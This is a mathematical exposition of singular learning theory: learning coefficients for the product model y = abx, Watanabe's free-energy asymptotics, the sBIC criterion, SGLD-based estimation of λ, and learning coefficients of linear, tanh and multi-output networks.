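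The shape of the parameter space can change λ in regular models too. For K = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, a straight edge through the best parameter cuts the disc K < ε in half and leaves λ = 1. But if the parameter space is the region |w₂| ≤ w₁², then λ = 3/2, by the same calculation as in the example for Jeffreys' prior.

Lin considers boundaries critical for model selection because the parameter space of a simple model often lies on the boundary of a more complex model's parameter space. When the simple model is true, the correct parameters of the complex model can lie on that boundary, where the shape of the parameter space affects the penalty.

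## Does the value hold for a finite random sample?

For y = abx, the value λ = 1/2 also holds for a random sample. The earlier calculations used the average loss K, but the log-likelihoods of n actual observations scatter around their average. When the true slope is 0, this scatter adds only a bounded random amount to the free energy, which still grows as ½ log n − log log n, as expected for λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Convergence is very slow, so an exponent measured at an ordinary sample size is well below 1/2.

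### The product model with the noise left in

With a true slope of 0, each y_i is pure noise. The log-likelihood of slope c minus that of slope 0 is

Σ (y_i² − (y_i − cx_i)²)/2 = c Σ x_i y_i − (c²/2) Σ x_i².

The inputs have mean square 1, so Σ x_i² is close to n. The sum Σ x_i y_i has mean 0 and variance n, so write it as √n·ξ, where ξ is approximately a standard normal variable. To leading order, the log-likelihood ratio is

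√n·cξ − nc²/2.

The first term is the fluctuation, which was missing from the earlier integral, and the second is −nK. The fluctuation isn't negligible, because both terms are of order 1 for slopes of order 1/√n, which contribute most of the integral.

With a and b uniform, the slope c = ab has prior density −½ log|c|. Substituting c = t/√n turns the marginal likelihood, divided by the likelihood at slope 0, into

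n^(−1/2) ∫ (¼ log n − ½ log|t|) exp(tξ − t²/2) dt.

The exponential is e^(ξ²/2) times a bell curve centred at ξ. Let A(ξ) be the average of log t² when t is normal with mean ξ and variance 1. For large n the expression then equals

√(π/8) n^(−1/2) e^(ξ²/2) (log n − A(ξ)).

At ξ = 0, A is −(γ + log 2), about −1.27, and this is the integral of exp(−nK) again. A(1) is −0.42 and A(2) is 1.04. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy relative to the truth's own log-likelihood:

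½ log n − log(log n − A(ξ)) − ξ²/2 + ½ log(8/π).

For large n, log(log n − A(ξ)) is close to log log n. That leaves ½ log n − log log n plus a random term that tends to 0.47 − ξ²/2.

| Relative free energy | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| n = 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 4.22 | 2.83 |

Larger values of |ξ| lower the free energy because some slopes fit the noise better than the true slope. The best-fitting slope is ξ/√n, which raises the log-likelihood by ξ²/2. This gain does not grow with n, so the columns rise by similar amounts (2.84, 2.79 and 2.68).

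### Watanabe's theorem

Watanabe proved that the same thing happens in general:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1), where Sₙ = −(1/n) Σ log q(X_i).

Sₙ is the empirical entropy, and nSₙ is minus the log-likelihood of the sample under the true distribution. O_p(1) is a random remainder that is bounded in probability, so a large enough fixed bound makes the chance of exceeding it as small as we like for all large n. Levine adds that the remainder converges in distribution. In a regular model, its limit is a constant minus half the sum of d squared standard normal variables. The limit for the product model contains only one squared normal, even though the model has two parameters, because the likelihood depends only on c. Lin states the theorem for models with finitely many outcomes and notes that the remainder's expectation also converges.

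Drton and Plummer (2013) summarise the theorem's conditions in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. The log-likelihood ratios must have power series in the parameters and a square-integrable bound, and the set of correct parameters must be compact. A further condition, relatively finite variance, limits the noise by requiring the mean square of log(q/p) to be at most a constant times its mean, K. This condition holds whenever the model contains the true distribution, as Takio and Suzuki (2025) note in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* relies on the same condition to treat true distributions outside the model.

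For a single parameter w, the condition immediately limits the noise in the total log-likelihood to the order of √(nK). The proof needs such a bound for all parameters at once, including those arbitrarily close to the zero set, where the ratio of the noise to √(nK) may have no limit. In the regular model with mean w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the noise is √n(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent normal variables. Its ratio to √(w₁² + w₂²) has no limit at the origin because it depends on the direction of approach. After the blow-up w₁ = u, w₂ = uv, the noise is √n·u(ξ₁ + vξ₂), a power of u times a smooth function.

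Resolution of singularities achieves this for any analytic model. Choose normal crossing coordinates in which K is exactly w^(2k), short for the product of the powers w_j^(2k_j). The log-likelihood ratio of a single observation is then divisible by w^k, and averaging over the sample gives

(1/n) Σ log(q(X_i)/p(X_i | w)) = w^(2k) − (1/√n) w^k ξₙ(w).

Here ξₙ(w) is a random function with mean zero. As n grows, it approaches a Gaussian process, whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. For y = abx, w^k is ab up to a constant factor, and ξₙ is the same random number at every w.

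It is now easy to see why the noise cannot change λ. Let M be the largest value of |ξₙ(w)|, which stays bounded in probability on a compact set. The noise in the total log-likelihood is √n·w^k ξₙ(w), and its size is at most nK/2 + M²/2. The likelihood ratio therefore lies between

e^(−M²/2) exp(−3nK/2) and e^(M²/2) exp(−nK/2).

Integrating these bounds over the prior gives the integral of exp(−nK) with n replaced by 3n/2 or n/2, which changes n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) only by a constant factor. So on each of the finitely many charts, the free energy changes by at most M²/2 plus a constant.

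Drton and Plummer checked the theorem on simulated data. Their model is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, unknown means and an unknown weight. For each sample size from 50 to 100, in steps of 10, they drew 200 samples and computed each marginal likelihood from ten million draws from the prior. They plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the truth, against log n, which should give a slope of −2λ. The slope was −2.98 for data from a genuine mixture, against a predicted −3, and −1.62 for data from a single standard normal, against a predicted −1.5. The predictions are close even at these quite small sample sizes, but m is 1 in both cases, so the simulation does not test the log log n term.

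### How well the posterior predicts

A Bayesian predicts the next observation with the model's density averaged over the posterior, the prior reweighted by the likelihood. Let Gₙ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this prediction. Levine gives Watanabe's result for its expectation:

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n).

For the product model with a true slope of 0, the expected error is about 1/(2n). For a regular model with two parameters it is 1/n, so the regular model needs twice as many observations to predict equally well.

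The link with the free energy is simple. The predictive density of observation n + 1 is Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so the expected error at n is the expected increase in Fₙ − nSₙ when one more observation arrives. The term λ log n increases by about λ/n. (The bounded remainder could in principle increase unevenly, so the formula for the error needs its own proof.)

By the same reasoning, the term −log log n lowers the error by about 1/(n log n). This correction is asymptotically small but large at practical sample sizes. Averaging the exact expression over ξ gives an error of about 0.36/n at n = 1,000 and 0.43/n at n = 1,000,000. The error of y = cx with a uniform prior is 1/(2n). The product model predicts somewhat better when the true slope is 0 because its prior favours slopes near 0.

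### Information criteria

BIC's penalty for the product model's two parameters is log n. Apart from the bounded term, the correct penalty when the true slope is 0 is ½ log n − log log n. At n = 1,000, BIC's penalty is 6.9 and the correct one is 1.5.

That comparison is a little unfair to BIC as people use it. Drton and Plummer point out that standard practice in singular models is to count the dimension of the set of distributions, not the number of parameters. The product model's distributions form a line, so the penalty in this version is ½ log n. Its coefficient matches λ here, and only the log log n term is missing. For the mean ab²x the penalty would still be ½ log n, although λ is 1/4 at a true slope of 0.

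Putting the right λ and m into the penalty runs into a circle, since both depend on the unknown truth. One cannot escape by estimating the truth first. In the product model the best-fitting slope is almost never exactly 0, so the estimate would give m = 1 even when the truth has m = 2. Drton and Plummer's criterion, the singular BIC or sBIC, averages over the possibilities instead. For each model and each of its submodels, it approximates the marginal likelihood by

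(maximum likelihood) × n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

using the λ and m that the model has when the truth is a typical member of the submodel. It then averages these approximations, weighting each by the approximate marginal likelihood of its submodel. The weights are themselves among the unknowns, which leads to a system of quadratic equations. Drton and Plummer prove that the system has exactly one positive solution, found by starting from the smallest model and working upwards.

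Take two candidates, pure noise and y = abx. Measure every likelihood relative to that of pure noise, and let R be the maximum likelihood of the product model, which is e^(ξ²/2) when the true slope is 0. If B is the approximate marginal likelihood of the product model, the equation reads

B = (1 · R n^(−1/2) log n + B · R n^(−1/2)) / (1 + B).

For n = 1,000 and ξ = 1 the positive solution is B = 0.291.

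| Method | Free energy relative to pure noise |
|---|---|
| Exact, uniform prior on a and b | 1.43 |
| Exact, standard normal priors | 1.85 |
| sBIC | 1.24 |
| BIC, counting one dimension | 2.95 |
| BIC, counting two parameters | 6.41 |

None of the criteria includes the constant that depends on the prior, so one should expect an error of at least a few tenths. If the data clearly ruled out a slope of 0, R would be very large, nearly all the weight would move to the approximation with m = 1, and sBIC would agree with the one-dimensional BIC.

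Under assumptions on the likelihood ratios and on how λ and m vary across submodels, Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount and that it selects the smallest true model with probability tending to 1. The second property is not a strong reason to use λ, because ordinary BIC also has it in many singular problems, as do criteria with quite different penalties. The case for sBIC therefore depends on the first property and on its performance in moderate samples.

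Drton and colleagues tested that performance on the latent tree models described earlier, in which correlations multiply along paths. Their first tree has five observed leaves and seven edges. They made the third leaf independent of the others, gave every remaining edge a correlation of 0.6, and used BIC and sBIC to choose among the 34 possible forests. They repeated this 100 times at each sample size: 25, 75 and 125. At 75 observations, sBIC already chose the smallest true forest more often than any other. BIC still tended to choose forests that were too small at 125, and it never chose the full tree. sBIC occasionally chose the full tree, which was larger than necessary.

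The full tree has dimension 12 and the smallest true forest has dimension 10, so BIC penalizes the tree by log n more than the forest. When the third leaf is independent, the tree's λ is 11/2 instead of 6, so sBIC penalizes it by only ½ log n more. At n = 75, the extra penalty is 2.2 under sBIC and 4.3 under BIC. A smaller penalty also helps the true forest against forests that are too small, because while the data remain compatible with a smaller forest, sBIC gives some weight to the lower λ that applies if that forest is true.

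The simulations used 50 random trees with 10 and 11 leaves, each with a random true subforest halfway between no edges and the full tree. sBIC found the smallest true model more often than BIC at the smaller sample sizes, but BIC did slightly better in very large samples.

These experiments do not cover the product model itself. In a tree with two leaves joined through one hidden node, the correlation between the leaves is ab, and the multiplicity m is 2 if the leaves are uncorrelated. But removing a hidden node with only two edges does not change the set of distributions, so the simulations left such trees out, and every candidate had m = 1.

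A simulation by Drton and Plummer comes closer. It uses reduced-rank regression, in which the matrix of regression coefficients is a product of two smaller matrices. With one input, one output and rank at most 1, the model is y = abx. They used 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, and ran 200 simulations at each sample size. At n = 300, sBIC found the correct rank in the vast majority of runs, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in virtually all of them. At n = 1,000, each criterion chose the wrong rank in only two runs.

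### Slow convergence and true slopes near zero

Suppose one knew only the integral of exp(−nK) for y = abx and tried to read λ from it, by plotting minus its logarithm against log n. The slope of that curve is

1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.27).

The slope is 0.33 at n = 100, 0.40 at n = 10,000 and 0.43 at n = 1,000,000. It reaches 0.45 at about 140 million observations, and 0.49 only at about 10^43. For y = cx, the slope is close to 1/2 even at small n. The logarithm accounts for the entire gap between the slope for y = abx and 1/2, so someone who knew that m = 2 could correct for it.

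A true slope of exactly 0 is also a special case. Let the true slope be c₀. The log-likelihood ratio relative to the truth is now √n(c − c₀)ξ − n(c − c₀)²/2, and the earlier derivation goes through with one change. The factor log n − A(ξ) becomes

log n − A(√n·c₀ + ξ).

When |c₀| is much smaller than 1/√n, the free energy is almost the same as for a true slope of 0. When |c₀| is much larger, A is close to log(nc₀²), so the log n terms in log n − A cancel. This leaves 2 log(1/|c₀|), which is constant in n, as m = 1 requires. The next table sets ξ = 0 and compares a true slope of 0 with one of 0.01. "Factor" means log n − A(√n·c₀), and "exponent" is the slope of minus the log integral against log n.

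| n | √n·c₀ for c₀ = 0.01 | Factor, c₀ = 0 | Factor, c₀ = 0.01 | Exponent, c₀ = 0 | Exponent, c₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.88 | 5.87 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10.48 | 9.63 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 15.09 | 9.22 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With 100 observations, the crossing at the origin affects a model whose true slope is 0.01 just as much as one whose true slope is 0. With a million observations, it no longer does. Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as n grows while the true slope stays fixed, so it is correct for both slopes, but it doesn't give the sample size at which the formula for the true slope becomes accurate. For any n, there are nonzero slopes so small that their formula is not yet accurate.

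For the mean ab²x, the exponent itself changes with |c₀|. The prior density of the slope c is roughly ½|c|^(−1/2) near 0, so the free energy grows like ¼ log n while |c₀| is well below 1/√n and like ½ log n once |c₀| is well above it.

The expected prediction error is largest at intermediate slopes. With n = 10,000, it is about 0.40/n at a true slope of 0, 0.53/n at 0.03 (three times 1/√n), and 0.50/n at 0.5. A prior concentrated near 0 pulls the estimated slope towards 0, and at 0.03 the data are not strong enough to offset this.

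### Estimating λ by sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it from samples of a tempered posterior, in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by a number β below 1. Let Lₙ(w) be minus the average log-likelihood per observation. The usual estimate at a trained parameter w* is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ over the tempered posterior − Lₙ(w*)).

Watanabe uses β = 1/log n. The regression y = cx, whose learning coefficient is ½, shows why tempering helps. With a flat prior and w* equal to the true slope, the estimate is ½ − βξ²/2. At β = 1, its average over random samples is 0 instead of ½. With β = 1/log n, the error βξ²/2 shrinks toward 0 as n grows.

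For the product model at the origin, leave the noise out and keep the uniform prior. The estimate is then exactly the slope of minus the log integral against log n, evaluated at nβ instead of n:

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.27).

With β = 1/log n, this gives 0.27 at n = 100, 0.38 at 10,000 and 0.42 at a million. In general, a multiplicity of m lowers the estimate by about (m−1)/log(nβ). Better sampling would not remove this reduction, because even a perfect sampler would return the lower value.

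Random data add their own error. Takio and Suzuki compare three estimators, all with errors of order 1/√(log n). At a million observations this is still 0.27, before multiplying by an unknown constant. In one experiment, they fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 observations from a single Poisson distribution with mean 3, where λ = 0.75. Watanabe's method, which compares two values of β, gave average estimates between 0.773 and 0.808, depending on the values chosen. Toru Imai's method, which uses the variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior, averaged 0.754. Takio and Suzuki's own method replaces one of Watanabe's two tempered averages with the log-loss of the posterior's predictions on the sample itself. It averaged 0.758 and had the lowest variance of the three, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

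Averages like these can obscure an occasional failure. In a test with a four-component Gaussian mixture and a true λ of 1.25, one bad sampling run gave estimates of 4.07 with Imai's method and 1.59 with theirs.

Neural networks require a sampler that takes less computation, usually SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), which runs gradient descent on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise at each step. A Gaussian prior centred on w*, with precision γ, keeps the samples near w*. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often use values of β other than 1/log n because SGLD then behaves better. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, nβ is 30 and γ is 0.01.

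The product model shows what such settings can do. With this Gaussian prior centred on the origin, the estimate is close to

1/2 − 1/(log(nβ/γ²) + 1.50).

For nβ = 30, the estimate is 0.43 with γ = 0.01 and 0.30 with γ = 1, so it depends strongly on the strength of the localisation. If nβ stays at 30, collecting more data does not bring the estimate any closer to 1/2. A small nβ also makes small slopes hard to detect. At nβ = 30, true slopes below about 1/√30, or 0.18, give much the same estimate as a slope of 0, even if they could easily be distinguished from 0 using the full data set.

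The sampler can add further errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices. The exact values of λ are known for these networks, and the product model is the smallest example, with two layers of width one. They point out that the existing convergence proofs for SGLD do not apply to these networks, because the proofs require the gradient of the log-likelihood to grow no faster than linearly. For y = abx, the gradient grows like the cube of the distance from the origin when a and b increase together.

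In Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, with up to about 100 million parameters, every sampler could produce accurate averages at some step size, but plain SGLD often diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. It also underestimated λ at the most degenerate parameters, though it was accurate at typical ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes but overestimated λ at typical parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, partly because it fails visibly when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

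Many applications need only the order of the estimates, for instance to see whether λ rises or falls during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often each sampler ranked pairs of parameters correctly, and the two adaptive variants again did best. But even a correct sampler can give different estimates at points with the same λ. In the product model, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, yet at any finite nβ the logarithm makes the estimate lower at the origin than at points far from it.

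## How far does the example carry over to neural networks and other models?

Until stated otherwise, the true function is zero. Every linear network with one input and one output then has λ = 1/2, whatever its depth and width, and so does a single nonlinear unit. Wide nonlinear networks also have a small λ, but for a different reason. In the product model y = abx, any smooth point of the zero set gives the correct λ, but in a tanh network with 128 hidden units, a typical smooth point gives a value about eleven times too large.

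### More layers

In a chain of L linear layers with one unit each, y has mean w₁w₂⋯w_L x, so K = w₁²w₂²⋯w_L²/2. Every k_j is 1 and, with a uniform prior, every h_j is 0. All L candidates for λ are therefore 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = L.

The volume follows from the formula for waiting times with equal rates. With t = √(2ε),

V(ε) = t (1 + log(1/t) + ... + (log(1/t))^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

| Layers | V at ε = 0.005 | V at ε = 0.0000005 |
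|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.00100 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.00791 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.0318 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.0867 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.840 |

Between the two columns ε falls by a factor of ten thousand, so a volume proportional to ε^λ with λ = 1/2 would fall by a factor of 100. With ten layers the volume falls by only 16%, because most of the prior already lies where K is tiny, as with the product of a hundred squared coordinates.

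### More outputs

Now give the model two outputs, each with its own pair of parameters, so that the means are a₁b₁x and a₂b₂x. Then

K = (a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂²)/2.

The two terms have no parameters in common, so their learning coefficients add up to λ = 1. The integral of exp(−nK) is the product of two copies of the integral for y = abx, each with a factor of log n, so m = 3.

In any such sum, the powers of the logarithm also add, so m − 1 is the sum of the values m_i − 1. With N such outputs, λ = N/2 and m = N + 1. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves a version of the addition rule that also allows a prior or volume factor for each term.

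The rule fails if the terms share parameters. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, gives learning coefficients for restricted Boltzmann machines, networks of binary units in which connections run only between observed and hidden units. With two observed units and one hidden unit, the result is the same as for the product model, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With three observed units, K is comparable to

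d₁²d₂² + d₁²d₃² + d₂²d₃²,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ describe the three connections. Adding the coefficients of the terms would give 3/2, but λ is 3/4. To see this, blow up the origin with d₁ = u, d₂ = uv and d₃ = uw. K becomes u⁴ times a function comparable to v² + w², and the volume factor is u², so the candidate for u is 3/4. The other factor gives 1. Making all three parameters small shrinks every term at once, which costs less volume than making the terms small separately.

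The zero set here is three lines that cross at the origin, and two of the d's are zero on each line. λ is 3/4 at the origin and 1 elsewhere on the lines. For y = abx, the crossing left λ unchanged and only added a logarithm.

### More hidden units

A linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output has mean (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and K = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)²/2. This is not a product of powers. Put a₁ = u, b₁ = uv₁, a₂ = uv₂ and b₂ = uv₃, which gives

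K = u⁴(v₁ + v₂v₃)²/2,

with volume factor |u|³. The expression v₁ + v₂v₃ can itself serve as a coordinate in place of v₁. The candidates are then 4/4 = 1 for u and 1/2 for the new coordinate, and the other charts agree by symmetry. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

The second hidden unit therefore removes the logarithm, because it makes the prior density of the slope finite at 0. With one unit and uniform priors, the density is −½ log|c|, which is infinite at c = 0. With two units, the slope is the sum of two independent variables with that density, so its density at 0 is the integral of (½ log|c|)² from −1 to 1, which is exactly 1. For small t, the volume is now about 2t instead of t(1 + log(1/t)). More units spread the slope out further, but the exponent of ε is still 1/2. With 100 units, the density at 0 is about 0.12, so the nearly correct parameters account for about 0.24t of the prior probability.

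### Linear networks in general

These results agree with a formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe proved for linear networks with one hidden layer, which Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, restates. Let the network have M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. If the true function is zero, λ is the smallest value of

(sM + (N − s)(H − s))/2

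as s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of N and H.

This can be read as counting equations. With M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, the network multiplies the inputs by a matrix B and then by a matrix A, and the true parameters are those with AB = 0. Requiring A to have rank s imposes (N − s)(H − s) equations on A, and AB = 0 then imposes sM equations on B. Each equation contributes 1/2, and λ is the smallest total over all possible s. For one input, one hidden unit and one output, s = 0 gives the line a = 0 and s = 1 gives the line b = 0. Both have a total of 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm. With two hidden units, s = 0 gives 1 and s = 1 gives 1/2, so there is no tie and no logarithm.

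In the product model, λ equals half the dimension of the set of functions that the model can represent. In larger linear networks, λ can be smaller than that. If M = N = H = d, the network can represent every d × d matrix, so half the dimension is d²/2, but λ is 3d²/8 for even d and (3d² + 1)/8 for odd d. For d = 2, λ is 3/2 and half the dimension is 2. A general upper bound for networks with one hidden layer gives d²/2 in this case, and Kurumadani uses this to show that the bound is not always exact.

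Aoyagi's 2025 paper covers any number of linear layers. Its formula selects a subset of the narrower layers and combines their widths. For a chain with all widths equal to 1, the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = L, as in the direct calculation. For widths 1, 2, 1, it gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The next table shows its results for networks in which every layer, including input and output, has 100 units.

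| Layers of weights | Parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 1 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,525 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,525 | 90,001 |

For width d and L ≥ d layers, the formula reduces to λ = d(d + 1)/4 and m = d(L − d) + 1. Adding more layers then leaves λ unchanged and increases m, which adds only logarithmic factors. In a chain of single units (d = 1), this holds from the first layer.

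Aoyagi shows that giving every layer a bias raises λ by half the number of outputs and does not change m. The biases in earlier layers add nothing further to λ, because the last layer's bias can absorb their effect. For example, the mean a(bx + c) + e has four parameters, with λ = 1 and m = 2.

### A nonlinear hidden layer

Most networks apply a nonlinear function in each hidden unit. A common choice in this literature is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin. With one input and one output the mean is

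a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ... + a_H tanh(b_H x).

The power series of tanh contains every odd power and no even ones. The coefficient of x^(2k−1) in the mean is therefore a nonzero constant times

P_k = a₁b₁^(2k−1) + ... + a_H b_H^(2k−1).

The network computes the zero function exactly when every P_k is zero, and K is comparable to P₁² + P₂² + P₃² + ⋯. Aoyagi shows that the first H of the sums P_k are enough. A linear network has only P₁.

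With one hidden unit, P_k = ab^(2k−1). Every term of K contains a²b², so K is a²b² times a positive factor. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the same values as for the linear model y = abx.

With two units it does. K is now comparable to

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)².

Parameters with b₁ and b₂ both below ε^(1/6) in size hold a share of the prior of order ε^(1/3). For these parameters, the second sum is at most of order ε^(1/2), so its square is at most of order ε, as small as K has to be. The first sum is typically of order ε^(1/6) but also has to be of order ε^(1/2), and this holds for only a fraction ε^(1/3) of the values of a₁ and a₂. Multiplying the two fractions gives a share of the prior of order ε^(2/3), so λ is at most 2/3.

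For H units, let every b_i be below ε^τ in size, which has probability of order ε^(Hτ). Then P_k is at most of order ε^((2k−1)τ). If (2k − 1)τ is at least 1/2, P_k is small enough without any restriction on the a's. Otherwise the condition on P_k leaves only a fraction ε^(1/2 − (2k−1)τ) of them. Suppose that i of the sums still need such a restriction. Since 1 + 3 + ... + (2i − 1) = i², the total exponent is

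Hτ + i/2 − i²τ.

Raising τ adds to this exponent at the rate H and takes away at the rate i², so it pays as long as i² is larger than H. As τ grows, more of the sums become small automatically and i falls. The best τ is 1/(4i + 2), with i the whole part of √H, and the exponent there is

(H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

This argument covers only one kind of region, so by itself it gives an upper bound on λ. Aoyagi proves that for one input the value is exact. The multiplicity is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. The scaling argument shows where the logarithm comes from. If H = i², raising τ has no net effect over a whole range, so many scales contribute equally, just as many ways of dividing the smallness between a and b did in y = abx.

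| Hidden units | Half the parameter count | λ at a typical point with all a_i = 0 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 5.65 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 2 |

A network with N outputs has N sums for each odd power, so Aoyagi's formula becomes (H + N(i² + i))/(4i + 2), where i is now √(H/N) rounded down. For 128 hidden units and two outputs, λ is 8.

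Kurumadani describes the same calculation as shopping on a budget, and this version extends to other activation functions. For one input and one output, the budget is H, one unit of money for each input weight. The shop sells one item for each power that appears in the activation's series, at a price equal to the power. The buyer takes the cheapest items first and spends any remaining money on a fraction of the next one. The number of items bought, including the fraction, is 2λ. For tanh, the prices are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a budget of 128, the buyer spends 121 on eleven items and the remaining 7 on 7/23 of the twelfth, so 2λ ≈ 11.30.

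The learning coefficient λ depends on which powers of x appear in the activation function's series. Their exponents are added up from the smallest until the total reaches the number of hidden units, with the last exponent counted as a fraction if only part of it fits, and λ is half the resulting count. A linear unit has only one power, so λ is 1/2 however many hidden units there are. The series for e^x − 1 contains every positive whole-number power. With 128 hidden units, the exponents 1 to 15 add up to 120 and the remaining 8 is half of 16, so the count is 15.5 and λ is 7.75. This is higher than for tanh, whose series has only odd powers. The swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), has the exponents 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, ... and gives 5.89, though Kurumadani's theorem guarantees only that this is an upper bound.

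### Why 64 is the wrong answer for 128 units

A simple calculation gives a much larger value for the network with 128 hidden units. If every a_i is zero, the output is zero whatever the b_i are, so 128 of the 256 directions are flat. Near a typical point of this kind, K is quadratic in the other 128 directions, and each contributes 1/2, for a total of 64.

That is the correct local learning coefficient at such a point, but the global coefficient is the smallest local one. When all the a_i and b_i are near zero, the small b_i alone make the sums P_k tiny for large k, and λ falls to 5.65.

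In 2026 an online essay critical of singular learning theory made this mistake. Its author counted the flat directions, judged that the more singular points would not lower the result, and gave 64 as the learning coefficient. A commenter objected, Watanabe pointed out the same error by email, and the author accepted the correction. (The essay's main argument concerns finite amounts of data, and its author thinks that it survives.)

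Counting flat directions gives the right λ for the product model, so one cannot learn from that model that the method can fail. Counting also works for the linear networks above, provided one counts on the part of the zero set with the most flat directions. In the tanh network with one input and one output, it works only for H = 1.

### Wide networks with many inputs

For two or more inputs, Aoyagi's papers give only upper bounds for tanh networks in general. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, derives one for networks with many more hidden units than inputs or outputs:

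λ ≤ α(M) H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)), with α(M) = (M/2)(2/(M − 1)!)^(1/(M+1)).

The constant α(M) is about 0.71 for one input and 1.26 for two, and it tends to e/2, about 1.36, as the number of inputs grows. For one input, the bound grows like √H, as the exact value does. With more inputs, the power of H is larger, because a function of many variables has many more low-degree terms, and shrinking the b's suppresses those terms less.

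Watanabe compares this network with one in which the input weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. The second network is a regular model with HN parameters, so its λ is HN/2. Training the input weights as well increases the number of parameters but can lower λ. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, λ is 1/2 for both networks, and the difference between them grows as the network gets wider.

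The free energy of a network with fixed input weights, averaged over the prior on those weights, is at least the free energy of the network that learns both layers. This related inequality holds for every sample size and every true distribution. It follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of minus a logarithm is at least minus the logarithm of the average.

Watanabe illustrates the bound with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. If the input weights are fixed, λ = 500,000, and if both layers are trained, the formula gives at most 13,737. But the formula assumes a network wide enough for terms of high degree to matter, and 10,000 hidden units are far too few for that, since 100 inputs already give 171,700 different cubic terms.

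Redoing the scaling argument directly for this network gives an exponent of 170,000. If all one million input weights are below ε^(1/6), the cubic terms are automatically small. This condition adds 1,000,000/6, or about 166,667, to the exponent. The 100 linear terms in each of the 100 outputs add 1/3 each, about 3,333 in total. Minimising the general bound from which Watanabe derives the formula also gives 170,000, as does Kurumadani's shopping rule. Learning both layers therefore still lowers λ to about a third of 500,000 or less, but the inequality does not support a reduction by a factor of 36.

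With one output and many inputs, the formula can exceed HN/2. But λ itself is at most HN/2, because of the points where all output weights are zero, so the larger value does not mean that learning the input weights raises λ.

### When the true function is not zero

A network that has learned something useful computes a nonzero function. Suppose the truth is a single tanh unit, a* tanh(b*x), and the model has two units. One unit has to reproduce the truth, and its two parameters contribute 1/2 each to the learning coefficient. If the other unit has a and b near zero, it contributes another 1/2, as in the product model, for a total of 3/2.

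The second unit can also copy the first. Suppose the two input weights are b* + δ₁ and b* + δ₂, with δ₁ and δ₂ small. To match the true function to first order in the δ's, the network needs a₁ + a₂ = a* and a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ = 0. When both conditions hold, the remaining error is of second order in δ₁. K is then comparable to p² + q² + δ₁⁴, where p and q measure how far the two conditions are from holding. This gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4, compared with λ = 2 for a regular model with four parameters.

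Kurumadani compares these two positions for larger networks with one input. With one output and tanh units, making the surplus units copy a true unit gives a learning coefficient at least as low as putting them near zero, provided there are at most nine surplus units. With more than nine, putting them near zero gives a lower value. Either way, the parameters that the true network requires contribute their full amount to the coefficient, and only those of the surplus units contribute less.

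### Test responses

Products of parameters also appear outside neural networks, as in the test-answer model of Suzuki and colleagues. Question j has discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j, and student i has ability θ_i, with θ₁ = 0. The log-odds that student i answers question j correctly are a_j(θ_i − b_j). The learning coefficient λ is half the sum of the Fisher matrix's rank and the number of questions for which a_j = 0 and b_j equals every θ_i.

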